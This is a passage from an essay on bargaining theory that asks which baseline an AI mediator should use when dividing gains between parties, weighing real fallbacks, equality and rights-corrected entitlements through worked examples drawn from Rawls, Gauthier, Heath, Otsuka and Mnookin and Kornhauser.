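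The starting point can decide who gets more evenings. If the mediator starts from silence and keeps Braithwaite's units, Luke gains 25 − 15*p* and Matthew gains 8 + 28*p*, where *p* is Matthew's share of the evenings. These gains are equal when *p* is 17/43, so the two men exactly swap shares. Nash's formula favours Matthew more, but starting from silence instead of noise reduces his share by a similar amount. Starting from noise, the formula gives him 13/14 of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, or about 40 evenings out of 43. Starting from silence, it gives him about 30.

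Rawls made the result look worse by changing the instruments. Suppose Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke is playing, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is then fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. Rawls first gave this example in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), where he says that Braithwaite's analysis lacks "the concept of morality". In *A Theory of Justice* he says more specifically that it lacks a status quo that is acceptable from a moral point of view, which places the fault in the reference point. His remedy is an equal starting position in which nobody knows what advantages they will have.

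Braithwaite starts from the outcome in which both men play, but it isn't clear that both would play if they failed to agree. If Luke is going to play regardless, Matthew gets 12 by staying quiet and only 8 by joining in. Luke would also rather give way than play over a determined Matthew. Playing over each other is a threat that each would prefer not to carry out. Ben, by contrast, would earn his 40 by carrying on with his business, which helps the case for using real fallbacks. "Threat advantage" is a poor description of the 15 he earns without Ana's equipment, whatever one thinks of the other 25.

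Someone defending the real fallbacks can also quote Rawls against this use of his argument. His 1958 paper is about the justice of social practices, meaning activities governed by a system of rules, and he explicitly leaves aside the justice of particular actions. He warns against requiring every change in the relative positions of particular people to be just in isolation. On that view, a bargain between Ana and Ben could be acceptable even if it reflected their bargaining power, as long as the rules on property, contracts and competition were just.

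This reply is strong when a friend helps the parties settle on one occasion, but weaker when an AI mediator applies the same formula to everyone who uses it. Such a formula is a rule for dividing benefits, and it is more like the practices Rawls had in mind than like a single bargain.

### Do terms that ignore power last?

Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), distinguished two accounts of what makes terms just. In *justice as mutual advantage*, just terms are those that self-interested people would settle on given their actual bargaining power, and people keep to them because doing so serves their interests. In *justice as impartiality*, just terms are those that people could reasonably accept whatever their position, and people keep to them because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others. Braithwaite's division of the evenings belongs to the first account and Rawls's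 objection to the second.

The best argument for mutual advantage is that terms which ignore power don't last. If an agreement gives strong parties less than they could get without it, they will refuse it or break it, and the weak will get nothing from it. Rawls traces this idea to the Greek Sophists, who saw justice as a pact between egoists that depends on a balance of power. Gilbert Harman argued that ordinary morality is partly such a bargain. In his view, this explains why morality condemns harming people more strongly than failing to help them, since the rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would mostly burden the rich.

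The argument succeeds against a proposal that gives Ben less than 40, but it is much weaker against one that gives him 50, because he would still lose 10 by leaving. Stability is therefore a reason to treat Ben's fallback as a lower limit on his share, but not as a starting point.

Terms that follow power closely can be unstable too. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 30 and 70, and a year later Ben's other customers disappear and his fallback drops to 20. An equal-gains split would now be 40 and 60, so Ana has a reason to reopen the deal. Every later change in the fallbacks gives one of them a similar reason. An even split would survive all of these changes as long as Ben's fallback stayed below 50.

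Rawls adds that when people think their practices are unjust, they may both know that one of them is being forced to accept terms the other would admit are unfair, and that this affects how they treat each other. Ana and Ben have to work together to earn the 100, so resentment could hurt Ben too.

### The deal they would have reached anyway

According to the argument from realism, Ana and Ben would get to 30 and 70 by themselves, whether or not Ben deserves 70, but only after weeks of haggling, fees and lost goodwill. A mediator that proposes those terms on the first day gives them the same division without the haggling, so neither has anything to complain about.

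This depends on a forecast, which may be wrong for a fallback like Ben's. If he can collect his 40 only by walking away, the outside option principle predicts a roughly even split, so a mediator aiming for the realistic deal would propose 50 and 50.

In the alternating-offers model, income that arrives during the dispute brings the forecast back to about 30 for Ana and 70 for Ben. Suppose that each round of delay again multiplies the value of a deal by 0.98, and that Ben earns 0.8 in every round without an agreement, for a long-run value of 40, while Ana earns nothing. Ana's offer has to match what Ben would get by refusing, which is his 0.8 for the round plus 0.98 times what he could secure on his own turn. Ben's offer has to match 0.98 times what Ana could secure on her next turn. The only pair of offers that meets both conditions is 69.7 from Ana to Ben and 29.7 from Ben to Ana.

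The general formula makes the comparison easy. If *b* is the long-run value of what Ben earns while they are still arguing, and δ is the discount factor for one round, Ana's offer to him is

(*b* + 100δ)/(1 + δ).

The offer is 49.5 when *b* is 0 and 69.7 when *b* is 40. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the offers approach 50 and 70. A strike fund works like *b* because it pays workers while a dispute lasts, but a job offer from another firm doesn't, because it pays only once a worker has left.

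Laboratory evidence also gives reasons to doubt the forecast of 30 and 70. The experiment by Binmore and colleagues favoured the outside option principle. In *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013), Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich tested how strongly people respond to disagreement payoffs. Subjects faced changing opponents, and the two sides' disagreement payoffs were unequal and varied from one bargain to the next. Both sides knew these payoffs and the total to be divided before bargaining began. In one version, they claimed shares simultaneously and received them only if the two claims fitted within the total. In another, they bargained freely. The experimenters used two totals, one four times the other.

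In both versions, people with higher disagreement payoffs got more, but the effect was much smaller than standard theory predicts for risk-neutral bargainers. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion couldn't explain the difference, but concern for the other side's payoff could. If Ana and Ben behaved like these subjects, they would settle between an even split and a 30–70 split. If the effect were half as strong as the theory predicts, for example, they would settle on 40 and 60.

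The rules for leaving the talks can also affect the outcome. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares a "bazaar", where only the person who receives an offer can walk away, with a "high-tech market", where the person who made the offer can also leave after a refusal. In theory, whoever makes the first offer does much better in the high-tech market, because the other side can no longer gain by threatening delay. Sloof's experimental results fit this prediction once he allowed for the many participants who disliked inequality. A company that hosts negotiations on its own platform decides when a party may close the case, so its rules could partly determine the outcome it forecasts.

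A realist can accept all this and tell the mediator to use the best available forecast of how haggling would end. If Ben keeps working with Ana's equipment throughout the talks, that forecast may well be close to 30 and 70. But the mediator is then using the expected result of haggling as its reference point instead of the fallbacks, and that result depends on more than how good each party's alternatives are. If Ben is also louder or a better bluffer, the forecast will be more favorable to him.

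Saving the parties the cost of haggling can also lead to a split other than 30 and 70. Suppose haggling would produce that split but cost Ana 10 and Ben 2. They would end up with 20 and 68, so a mediator that prevents the haggling saves them 12. Any deal that gives Ana between 20 and 32 then beats haggling for both. If the mediator shares the savings equally, Ana gets 26 and Ben gets 74. Ana gets less than 30 because haggling would have cost her more than Ben. A realist who wants to avoid this result has to explain why the mediator should start from the split before the costs of haggling are subtracted, instead of from what the parties would really have been left with.

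### Restraint

The argument from restraint is based on the mediator's role, which is to help both parties. In a dispute between Ana and Ben, raising Ana from 30 to 50 leaves Ben with 20 less. If the mediator does this because it thinks Ben has too much power, it has taken Ana's side. So it should take the parties' power as given, whatever it thinks of how they got it. Many human mediators recognise a professional duty of neutrality that seems to support this conclusion.

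The objection is that Ben loses 20 only in comparison with a split of 30 and 70. Compared with an even split, the 30 and 70 proposal takes 20 away from Ana. The argument assumes that the real fallbacks are the neutral starting point, which is what it was meant to prove. In the case of the two musicians, Matthew gets 9 more evenings if the starting point is noise rather than silence, and Luke gets 9 fewer. A mediator that accepts the existing distribution of power is also making a choice that benefits one side.

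Fallbacks also depend on man-made rules. In Nicholas and Rai's experiment, the amount the stronger side keeps after a refusal can represent different legal regimes. If the law gave every neighbour a right to quiet evenings, Matthew would need Luke's permission to play, and noise would no longer be the obvious result if they failed to agree.

The best reply is that the mediator didn't make the rules that shape the parties' alternatives. A legislature can change the law on noise or wages, voters can replace the legislature, and people can appeal against a court's decision. Nobody elected the mediator, and the parties asked it to help settle one dispute. If the rules give some people too much power, the remedy is to change them for everyone. A mediator that corrects the balance case by case would impose its own view of fairness on whoever used it. It also seems odd to blame the formula that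 divides the gains for unfairness that existed before anyone applied it.

That reply works well for the 15 that Ben can earn with his own tools, but badly for the equipment, because existing law already says that the equipment belongs to Ana. A mediator that credits Ben with the 25 he earns from it lets him benefit from ignoring the law, and so fails to defer to the law itself. Even David Gauthier, who wanted to derive justice from a bargain between self-interested people, did not let them count advantages they had gained by making the other side worse off.

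The reply is also weaker than it seems. Ben's power is his ability to leave with 40, and he keeps it when a mediator proposes 50 each.

Ben could answer that people take a proposal from a supposedly impartial mediator seriously, and that refusing an even split would make him look greedy. He would be right, but a proposal of 30 and 70 puts the same kind of pressure on Ana. To avoid pressuring either of them, a mediator would have to stop proposing terms and only carry messages.

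## Equality as the baseline

A mediator that doesn't start from Ben's 40 needs another baseline, and equality is the obvious candidate. An equal baseline can mean an equal division of whatever is at stake, equal gains from an equal starting point, or the terms the parties would agree to if neither had leverage. These meanings are easy to confuse in Ana and Ben's case because they are dividing a fixed sum of money, and all three give them 50 each.

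The three ideas lead to different results when one person can do more with a resource than the other. Suppose a café lends its kitchen to two cooks, Cara and Dan, for 12 hours a week. Cara earns 10 an hour there and Dan earns 5, and either can pay the other for kitchen time.

| Baseline | Cara's hours | Cara pays Dan | Cara ends with | Dan ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division of the hours | 6 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
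| Equal gains, starting from equal hours | 12 | 45 | 75 | 45 |
| Terms without leverage | 12 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the second row, Cara buys Dan's six hours, which are worth 60 to her and 30 to him. At a price of 45, each gains 15. In the third row, both cooks have the same fallback in money, so they give Cara all the hours and split the 120 she earns equally.

Both cooks prefer the second row to the first, so equal hours would be a poor final agreement. The choice between the second and third rows depends on how one views Cara's skill. With equal hours she could earn 60 alone and Dan only 30, which gives her leverage. Someone who thinks she is entitled to the benefits of her skill will favour 75 for Cara and 45 for Dan, while someone who sees her skill as good luck may favour 60 each.

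The three ideas also give different results when contributions are unequal. *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice* (Heath, 2006) describes two people with $100 and $900 in accounts that pay no interest. Together they could open an account that pays 5%, or $50 a year. If a mediator first equalised their savings, each would end the year with $525. If neither has leverage, they can keep their own savings and split the interest, $25 each. Gauthier's theory recommends this split. Heath admits that even this split is too egalitarian for most people, who would give $45 to the person who put in $900.

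On Barry's account of justice as mutual advantage, the larger depositor would hold out for more. Heath replies that the smaller depositor can hold out just as credibly, because neither earns any interest without the other. This is true only if they have nobody else to pool with. If a dozen other people have $100 to spare, the person with $900 can choose among them.

### Rawls's benchmark

The equal starting position in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, in which nobody knows their own advantages, is a version of bargaining without leverage. Rawls also imagines a society in which everyone has the same rights, income and wealth, and calls it "a benchmark for judging improvements". He accepts inequalities that make everyone better off than they would be in that society.

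Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, set out the reasoning behind the benchmark in two stages:

1. People don't deserve their talents, so talents are no reason for unequal shares at the outset. The initial shares should therefore be equal.
2. Some unequal distributions would make everyone better off, for example because higher pay leads talented people to produce more. It would be irrational to refuse all of them. People should choose the most equal distribution among those that leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

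On this reading, the argument leads to Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995) observed that this defence of inequality had often won over even committed egalitarians, but he thought that its first stage undermined its second. To illustrate his objection, suppose that everyone has 10 under equality, and that higher pay for the talented gives them 20 and everyone else 12. If the talented worked just as hard without the extra pay, everyone could have 16. If their talents gave them no claim to a larger share at the start, it is hard to see why they should get 20 now.

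Fisher and McClennen reply that insisting on equality at 16 each is still irrational, because another distribution will give the talented more than 16 and everyone else no less. This reply assumes that the total can grow further. If talented people are already producing as much as they would for higher pay, any raise for them has to come out of other people's shares.

Barry's defence was instead that people have a basic right to choose their occupation, so nobody may force a surgeon to work for a cleaner's wage. That is a strong argument against compulsion, but Cohen was asking what talented people would do voluntarily if they accepted the case for starting from equality.

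Ana and Ben could have the same dispute if Ben offered to work weekends, raising their joint earnings from 100 to 130, on condition that he gets 75 and Ana gets 55. Both would get more than 50. If Ben values the rest he loses at 20, his 75 is worth 55 to him, the same as Ana's share. If he doesn't mind working weekends, he gets 20 more than Ana only because he can refuse to do the work. A mediator would have to find out which is true, and Ben has a reason to exaggerate how tired he will be.

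### Too many improvements on equality

Even if the argument is consistent, the benchmark may allow several unequal outcomes. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, compares two economies. The less advantaged group earns $50,000 and the more advantaged group $75,000 in the first, while they earn $40,000 and $100,000 in the second. If equal division would leave everyone with $30,000, everyone is better off in either economy than under equal division.

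In his late work, Rawls argued for the first kind of economy by starting at equal division and gradually allowing more inequality. Everyone gains until the worse-off group has as much as it can get. Any further step would help the better-off at the expense of the worse-off, so society should stop there. Otsuka objects that the steps stand for different tax rates, and a society can adopt any of them directly. If it went straight from equality to $40,000 and $100,000, everyone would gain too. The better-off group would then lose from a move to $50,000 and $75,000.

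He also recalls Robert Nozick's objection that the difference principle amounts to the less talented saying they will cooperate only if they get as much as possible, and that the more talented could make the same demand. A benchmark of equal division favours neither demand.

Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but does so by comparing the complaints that particular people could make. Someone on $40,000 can object that the other group would have been better off than them anyway and has gained even more at their expense. He accepts that if the worse-off lost very little and the better-off gained a great deal, the better-off might have the stronger complaint.

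The problem is often easier in a single bargain, because the parties can pay each other. Suppose one contract gives Ana 55 and Ben 75, and another gives her 52 and him 100. The difference principle favours the first. But if Ben can pay Ana 24 under the second contract without affecting what they earn, both end up with 76. Societies can't redistribute so easily, since taxes may change how much people work.

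Some choices remain open even then. Otsuka describes two possible economies, one that rewards mathematical skill and one that rewards manual skill. The worst-off group earns $50,000 in both, but different people are in it in each economy. The difference principle treats the two economies as equally good. If Ana and Ben could not pay each other and had to choose between a contract that gave her 75 and him 50 and one that did the reverse, the principle would give a mediator no reason to favour either contract.

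Rawls didn't intend the principle for such cases. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he says his theory starts with a society's main institutions and doesn't seek first principles that apply equally to every subject. *Why the Basic Structure?* explains that people can meet the demands of justice by following and sustaining just institutions, without having to do as much as possible for the worst-off in their own choices. So a mediator can borrow his benchmark, but needs a separate argument for applying it to Ana and Ben.

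If a mediator uses equal division as its benchmark and the total is fixed at 100, it proposes 50 each, since any other division makes someone worse off than the benchmark. When the total can grow, the mediator can propose any deal that gives both parties more than an equal division would. It then needs another rule to choose among those deals, such as favouring the worse-off party or sharing the extra gains equally.

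Rawls's other idea, choosing without knowing who you are, is even less decisive here. If Ana and Ben each had an even chance of ending up in either position, a 30–70 split would be worth 50 to each of them on average, the same as an even split. Because both are risk-neutral, they would have no preference. They would prefer 50 each only if they had some aversion to risk or shared Rawls's special concern for the worst position.

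### What counts as the thing to divide

Before a mediator can propose equal shares, it has to decide what to share. Ana and Ben will earn 100, partly by using Ana's equipment. If she first takes 25 for the equipment and they halve the other 75, she gets 62.5 and Ben gets 37.5. He would refuse, since he can get 40 by himself. If the mediator instead splits equally only the 60 that cooperation adds to their real fallbacks, Ana again gets 30 and Ben gets 70.

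Heath shows that how much people have to share can depend on what counts as cooperation. In Gauthier's theory, people bring their property and talents to the bargain and share only the gains from working together. On a view closer to Thomas Hobbes's, property itself is a product of cooperation, because it depends on other people not stealing. Even someone who produces nothing then contributes by respecting other people's property, and there is far more to share. The 15 that Ben could earn without Ana's equipment also depends on other people's restraint, but Ana is only one of those people, so this is a weak reason for giving her half of it.

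The number of shares can be just as contentious. If Ben turns out to be a firm with three partners, equal shares per side give Ana 50 and each partner about 17, while equal shares per person give everyone 25. Families face the same choice when one branch has a single heir and another has three. Counting people seems fairer if each has an independent claim, but it lets a side increase its total by adding members. Counting sides prevents this, but gives each member of a larger side less.

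When people have worked for the money they are dividing, equality could mean equal payments or equal gains after subtracting each person's effort. Suppose Cara works 30 hours on a catering job, Dan works 10, and the job pays 100. If an hour's effort is as bad for each of them as losing 1, equal payments leave Cara 20 better off and Dan 40 better off. Paying her 60 and him 40 leaves each of them 30 better off, while paying by the hour would give her 75 and him 25. The bargain they would make without leverage depends on when they make it. Before the job, Cara can refuse to work the extra hours unless Dan compensates her for them. Afterwards she can't get those hours back, and if the customer won't pay until they agree on a division, their positions are equal and they would settle on 50 each.

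Equality is harder to use as a baseline when the parties have unequal needs. Otsuka discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family with one healthy child and one disabled child must choose between the city and the suburbs. In Otsuka's version, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburbs, and the disabled child's would be 10 in the city and 6 in the suburbs. Someone with an even chance of being either child would expect 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburbs, and so would prefer the suburbs. Otsuka favours the city, because the disabled child is worse off in either place and has the stronger claim. A mediator that asked what people would accept if they didn't know which party they were could therefore favour the less needy party.

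It doesn't follow that Ben should pay for all of Ana's needs. If she needs 20 for medical treatment and they set that aside before dividing the rest equally, she gets 60 and he gets 40, which leaves him no better off than without a deal. Heath points out that most people want to meet the basic needs of people with disabilities, not to compensate them for every disadvantage. Societies provide dialysis but don't hold lotteries to choose live kidney donors. Heath suggests the duty to help may come from another principle, such as a duty of rescue. If so, it isn't obvious why Ben should bear it just because he is doing business with Ana.

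Equal money also needn't bring equal satisfaction. If Ben needs twice as much money as Ana to be equally satisfied, a mediator aiming for equal satisfaction would give him about 67 and her about 33. This rewards expensive tastes and gives both of them a reason to say they are hard to please. Measuring equality in money avoids comparing their satisfaction, but it ignores real differences in what money can do for people. Even the claim that a deal benefits everyone depends on the measure. Fisher and McClennen discuss the possibility that when the rich get richer and poorer people's incomes stay the same, the wider gap itself harms the poor.

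Under Ronald Dworkin's envy test, shares are equal if nobody would prefer someone else's, so there is no need to compare levels of satisfaction. All three of Cara and Dan's arrangements pass if the test covers only hours and money. But Dworkin also counts natural talents as part of what each person has. If Dan can imagine having Cara's skill as well as her hours and payments, he would prefer her position in the first two arrangements, and only the arrangement with 60 each passes. The mediator therefore still has to decide whether Cara's skill is one of the things to equalise.

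### Equality as a default

Given these disagreements, a mediator might propose equal shares simply because it has no accepted reason to favour anyone. In *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, Gosepath (2014) defends a rule of this kind, under which everyone gets an equal share unless relevant differences justify unequal shares on grounds everyone could accept.

Rabinowicz (2011) gives a more mathematical defence of equal division in *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness*. He treats unfairness as the distance between what people get and what they deserve. If nothing the mediator knows distinguishes the parties, an equal division lies at the centre of the divisions they might deserve, so it should have the smallest expected unfairness.

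Suppose the mediator thinks Ana's fair share is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70. Proposing an equal split of 50 would be off by 13.3 on average and by 20 at most. Proposing 30 would be off by 20 on average and by 40 at most. Equality can be a sensible guess even when the mediator is certain it isn't the fair answer. If the only possibilities are 30 and 70, every proposal from 30 to 70 has an average error of 20, but 50 has the smallest maximum error. Whether equality is the best guess depends on how the mediator measures unfairness and on which proposals are available. Rabinowicz gives the example of two deserving students and two scholarships, one better than the other. The only equal treatment is to give neither student one, which would be grossly unfair, so he would toss a coin.

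This defence applies only while the mediator is ignorant. *On the presumption of equality* recommends equal shares when the person distributing the goods doesn't know the right criterion or the relevant facts, and can't wait. An AI mediator can usually ask more questions. In Ana and Ben's case it already knows about his fallback and her equipment, and they disagree about whether those facts should count. It could count a reason for unequal shares only if both parties accept it, but then whoever benefits from equal shares could keep them by rejecting every such reason. If Dan had done nine-tenths of the work on a job, Cara could get half the pay just by denying that work matters. To prevent this, the mediator would have to judge which objections are reasonable, and it would no longer be neutral between their views of fairness.

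Critics also question why equality should be the default. Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, argues that respect for people's equal worth doesn't by itself require equal shares. It is also compatible with giving people what they deserve, letting them keep what their own talents earn, or holding a winner-take-all lottery. In her view, Rawls does defend the equal starting point, but only through his social contract, so his defence will appeal mainly to people who accept that approach. Ben could just as well propose that people keep what they have until someone gives a good reason to change it.

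The presumption of equality also doesn't settle the original disagreement about Ana and Ben. A mediator with no accepted reason to favour either of them could follow it by halving either the 60 they gain over their real fallbacks or the whole 100.

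## Rights and entitlements as the baseline

Halving the gains over the real fallbacks leaves Ben with the full benefit of Ana's equipment, while halving the whole 100 ignores the 15 he can earn without it. A mediator that starts from rights-corrected fallbacks counts the 15 for Ben and credits Ana with the rest. The procedure has three steps:

1. List what each party is entitled to. Ana owns the equipment, Ben owns his other tools, and neither has to work with the other.
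2. Work out what each would get without a deal if both respected those entitlements: 25 for Ana and 15 for Ben.
3. Share the surplus from there, which gives 55 and 45 if they split it equally.

Ben will still refuse anything under 40, and the corrected proposal gives him 45. But if *e* is the part of his 40 that comes from the equipment, the proposal gives him 70 − *e*, so he refuses it once *e* is more than 30. Ben is therefore most likely to refuse the corrected proposal when he has taken the most. If he does, the mediator could propose 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben, the least he will accept, or advise Ana to recover her equipment before she bargains.

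It also has to decide how far back to go. If Ben earned another 10 with the equipment last year and Ana is entitled to that too, she starts at 35 and he starts at 5. The deal would then give him 35, so he would turn it down.

### Laws, contracts and prices

Legal rights are the obvious place to start the list, since a mediator can look them up and a court can settle disputes about them. The mediator can't settle those disputes itself, so if Ana and Ben disagree about who owns the equipment, it can only predict what a judge would decide.

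An earlier agreement can change what the parties are entitled to. If Ana lent Ben the equipment until next year, he is entitled to keep using it, and her starting payoff drops back to 0. Similarly, the bakery partners' agreement to own equal halves would give Daniel a claim to his half. Agreements make an attractive baseline because the parties chose them, but they also preserve any leverage one side had at the time. For example, Ana may have lent the equipment because she needed Ben's goodwill.

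People who dispute an agreement tend to argue about what it means or whether it still binds them. Whether it still binds them depends partly on what it covers. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) reports that some American states let divorcing couples make their agreement on property and alimony final, but a court could reopen the terms on custody and child support at any time until the child grew up.

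A mediator can also use a fair price as the baseline. It could assume that Ben keeps the equipment and pays the going rent instead of returning it. If similar equipment rents for 10, Ana starts at 10 and Ben at 30.

| What Ana is entitled to | Ana starts at | Ben starts at | Ana gets | Ben gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The return of her equipment | 25 | 15 | 55 | 45 |
| A market rent of 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
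| Nothing yet, because she lent it | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Ana owns the equipment in every row. She does worse when Ben pays rent than when he returns the equipment, because the rent is less than the equipment is worth to her and Ben can keep the equipment without asking whether she wants to rent it out at that price.

Sometimes a fair price settles the whole deal, with no surplus left to share. A driver stranded at night might be willing to pay 1,000 for a tow that costs the truck's owner 60 and usually sells for 100. If a mediator splits the gains equally, measured from what each side would have without a deal, the price is 530. A mediator that treats the usual price as the fair one proposes 100, which still leaves the truck's owner with a profit of 40.

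The owner may object that 100 is the daytime price and few trucks go out in the snow. Both sides then have to agree on which market to compare with, and for unusual goods there may be no market. Market prices also depend on other people's fallbacks. In Sen's example of the hungry worker, if every employer can hire someone for 10, the market wage is 10 for a day's work worth 100. So a market price protects someone whose need is unusual, like the stranded driver, but not someone whose need is common.

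### Gauthier's proviso

Someone who distrusts existing laws and prices can use a moral theory to decide what people may bring to a bargain. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects two starting points that other theorists had proposed: what people would get if each pursued their own interests without cooperating, and what they would get if they carried out their threats. He requires a starting point free of "bettering oneself through worsening the situation of others". He calls this condition the *proviso*, after John Locke's demand that people who take land or goods from nature leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else.

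To apply the proviso, Gauthier compares each person's situation with what it would be if the other weren't there. Without Ana, Ben would earn 15, so he is better off with the 40 he has now. Without Ben, Ana would have her equipment and earn 25, so she is worse off with the 0 she has now. Ben has gained at her expense, and the proviso sets the starting payoffs at 25 for Ana and 15 for Ben.

Gauthier's original rule for dividing the surplus also gives 55 and 45. It makes the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each person's concession as a share of the most they could gain. Ana could hope for 85, since Ben wouldn't accept less than 15, and Ben could hope for 75, since Ana wouldn't accept less than 25. At 55 and 45, each gives up 30 of a possible gain of 60, or half. Under any other division, one of them gives up more than half.

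A person can harm someone without violating the proviso. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth, 1988) discusses Gauthier's example of two people who fish the same river. The one upstream dumps waste that kills many of the other's fish. Gauthier doesn't count this as taking advantage, because the polluter would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. By the same reasoning, Braithwaite's two musicians with the thin wall could both keep playing, since neither gains from having a neighbour to disturb. The proviso therefore doesn't change their starting point, though it does correct Ben's.

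Gauthier argues that Ben should accept a correction that leaves him 25 worse off, even if he cares only about himself, because Ana won't keep to a deal that starts from a seizure. In a passage quoted in Crawl Across the Ocean's *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he imagines someone seizing the products of his labour and then offering a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." This is a good reason for Ben to be careful if he needs Ana to work hard when he isn't watching, but the argument is weak if a court will enforce the contract or she only has to hand over some money.

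Hubin and Lambeth object that comparing what someone does with what would have happened in their absence can excuse serious wrongs. They imagine a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is an even crueller one. Without the first owner, the slaves would belong to the second and be worse off, so on Gauthier's test the first owner doesn't worsen their situation. Ben could use the same defence if he could show that a thief down the road would otherwise have taken Ana's equipment.

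The proviso can also forbid too much. Hubin and Lambeth describe two farmers, one skilled and one not. The skilled farmer enjoys outdoing his neighbour, and the neighbour would rather he weren't there. By farming well, the skilled farmer benefits himself and makes his neighbour worse off, so under the proviso he would have to compensate the neighbour before he could use his skill to the full. In a mediation, this would reward people for resenting each other. Gauthier avoids the problem by assuming that the parties take no interest in how others fare. Hubin and Lambeth reply that real people do, and that they may have no reason to comply with a bargain between people who don't.

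They still find it attractive to start from a position in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but they object to using the proviso to work out what those rights are. *Liberties, Not Rights* makes the related argument that Gauthier's account of property leaves people free to use things but gives them few rights against interference. If that is right, Ana may need property law as well as the proviso to show that Ben must return the equipment.

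Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, finds it odd that a theory of morality by agreement takes people's rights and unequal talents as given, and suggests that people should first agree on the rights too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a dilemma for such theories. If they add moral limits to the starting point, it is unclear how much the agreement itself contributes, but without such limits the result may simply reflect threats.

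*Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) rejects Gauthier's comparison with a world in which the parties never met, and measures gains from what would happen if they failed to agree. For Ana and Ben, that means 0 and 40. The essay blog Hands and Cities asks why a rational egoist should honour the result of a hypothetical bargain, and how anyone would decide which facts of their present life to carry into it. Ben could put the first question to a mediator that corrected his fallback on Gauthier's grounds alone, but he would find it harder to dismiss a judge.

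### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

When a party can enforce a right in court, the right becomes part of that party's real fallback. Mnookin and Kornhauser made this argument about divorce. Probably fewer than one in ten American divorces involved a dispute that went to a contested hearing, but couples who settled privately bargained with a judge's likely order in mind. Mnookin and Kornhauser call what each spouse could expect from a court a *bargaining endowment*. If a judge would give the mother custody and the father two weekends a month, neither will accept a deal they like less, though they may still trade money for time with the child.

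In the simplest example, a couple has to divide shares worth $10,000. A court would certainly give each of them half, but going to court would cost each of them $1,000. Their real fallbacks are therefore $4,000 each, while their rights are worth $5,000 each. Splitting the gains equally gives them $5,000 each from either starting point, because their court costs are equal. The husband might threaten to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500, but suing would leave him with only $4,000. She has no reason to believe him unless she thinks he is spiteful enough to pay for a court case.

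The two baselines separate when the outcome is uncertain or the costs are unequal. Suppose a customer refuses to pay the 50 that Cara charged for a catering job. She has a 70% chance of winning in court, and suing would cost her 20 whether she won or lost. Her fallback is

0.7 × 50 − 20 = 15.

If the customer really owes her the money, her rights-corrected fallback is 50.

The customer can expect to lose 35 in court, plus legal costs. If those costs are also 20, any payment between 15 and 55 is better for both sides than a trial, and the equal-gains payment is 35. If the customer has a staff lawyer and would spend only 4 on the case, the range is 15 to 39 and the equal-gains payment falls to 27. In general, the equal-gains payment is the expected judgment plus half the defendant's costs, minus half the claimant's. Mnookin and Kornhauser observed the same pattern in divorce, where the spouse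 who can better bear the costs of a dispute has the advantage in bargaining.

Delay and fear of losing widen the gap between what Cara is owed and what her claim is worth to her. Each row of the table adds one more difficulty. The judgment comes after two years, Cara discounts future money by 10% a year, and she pays her costs at the start. For the last row, she has savings of 25 and values her total wealth at its square root, so she is strongly averse to being left with 5.

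| What Cara faces | What her claim is worth to her now |
| --- | --- |
| The customer pays in full | 50 |
| A 30% chance of losing | 35 |
| Costs of 20 | 15 |
| A two-year wait | 9 |
| Fear of losing | 4.5 |

Mnookin and Kornhauser were especially concerned about how vague laws affect cautious people. They compared two custody rules, neither of which favours mothers or fathers. One would give each parent half of the child's time. Under the other, a judge decides in "the best interests of the child", and the parents may have no idea who will win. A parent who can't bear the risk of losing the child will accept less than half the time to avoid a trial, while a parent who doesn't mind gambling can hold out for more. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this ironic and tragic, because most people would expect a good parent to refuse the gamble. Parents are also more likely to need a lawyer under a vague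 rule, just to find out how strong their position is.

The same arithmetic can explain why Ben still has Ana's equipment. Suppose she has a 70% chance of recovering it, suing would cost her 20, and defending would cost him 5. Her expected judgment is 17.5, less than the cost of suing, so the real fallbacks stay at 0 for her and 40 for him. If she could use a small-claims court for 5, she would sue. Without a deal, she could then expect 12.5 and he could expect 17.5, and an equal-gains split would give her 47.5 and him 52.5.

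If the costs are as they were originally but the loser has to pay both sides' lawyers, Ben would expect to end up with only 5 by fighting the case, so he would do better to return the equipment and earn 15. The real fallbacks then become 25 and 15, the same as the rights-corrected ones. A mediator that did not consider rights would propose 55 and 45.

A right can change a relationship even if nobody uses it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law: Divorce Laws and Family Distress* studies American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. It treats these laws as transferring bargaining power to abused spouses, which could stop the violence even in marriages that continue.

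But people can bargain with their rights only if they know about them. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* draws on interviews with a small group of recently divorced men and women. Its hypothesis is that the law's effect depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they turn to for information. If so, an AI mediator could strengthen a party's position just by explaining what a court would probably do.

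### Software built on legal standards

Researchers in Australia were already building software for this purpose in the 1990s. Split-Up, by Andrew Stranieri and John Zeleznikow, predicted what percentage of a couple's property a court would award to each spouse. Zeleznikow then worked with Emilia Bellucci on Family_Winner, which started from preferences instead. Each spouse divided points among the disputed items, and the program searched for trades that gave both what they cared about most.

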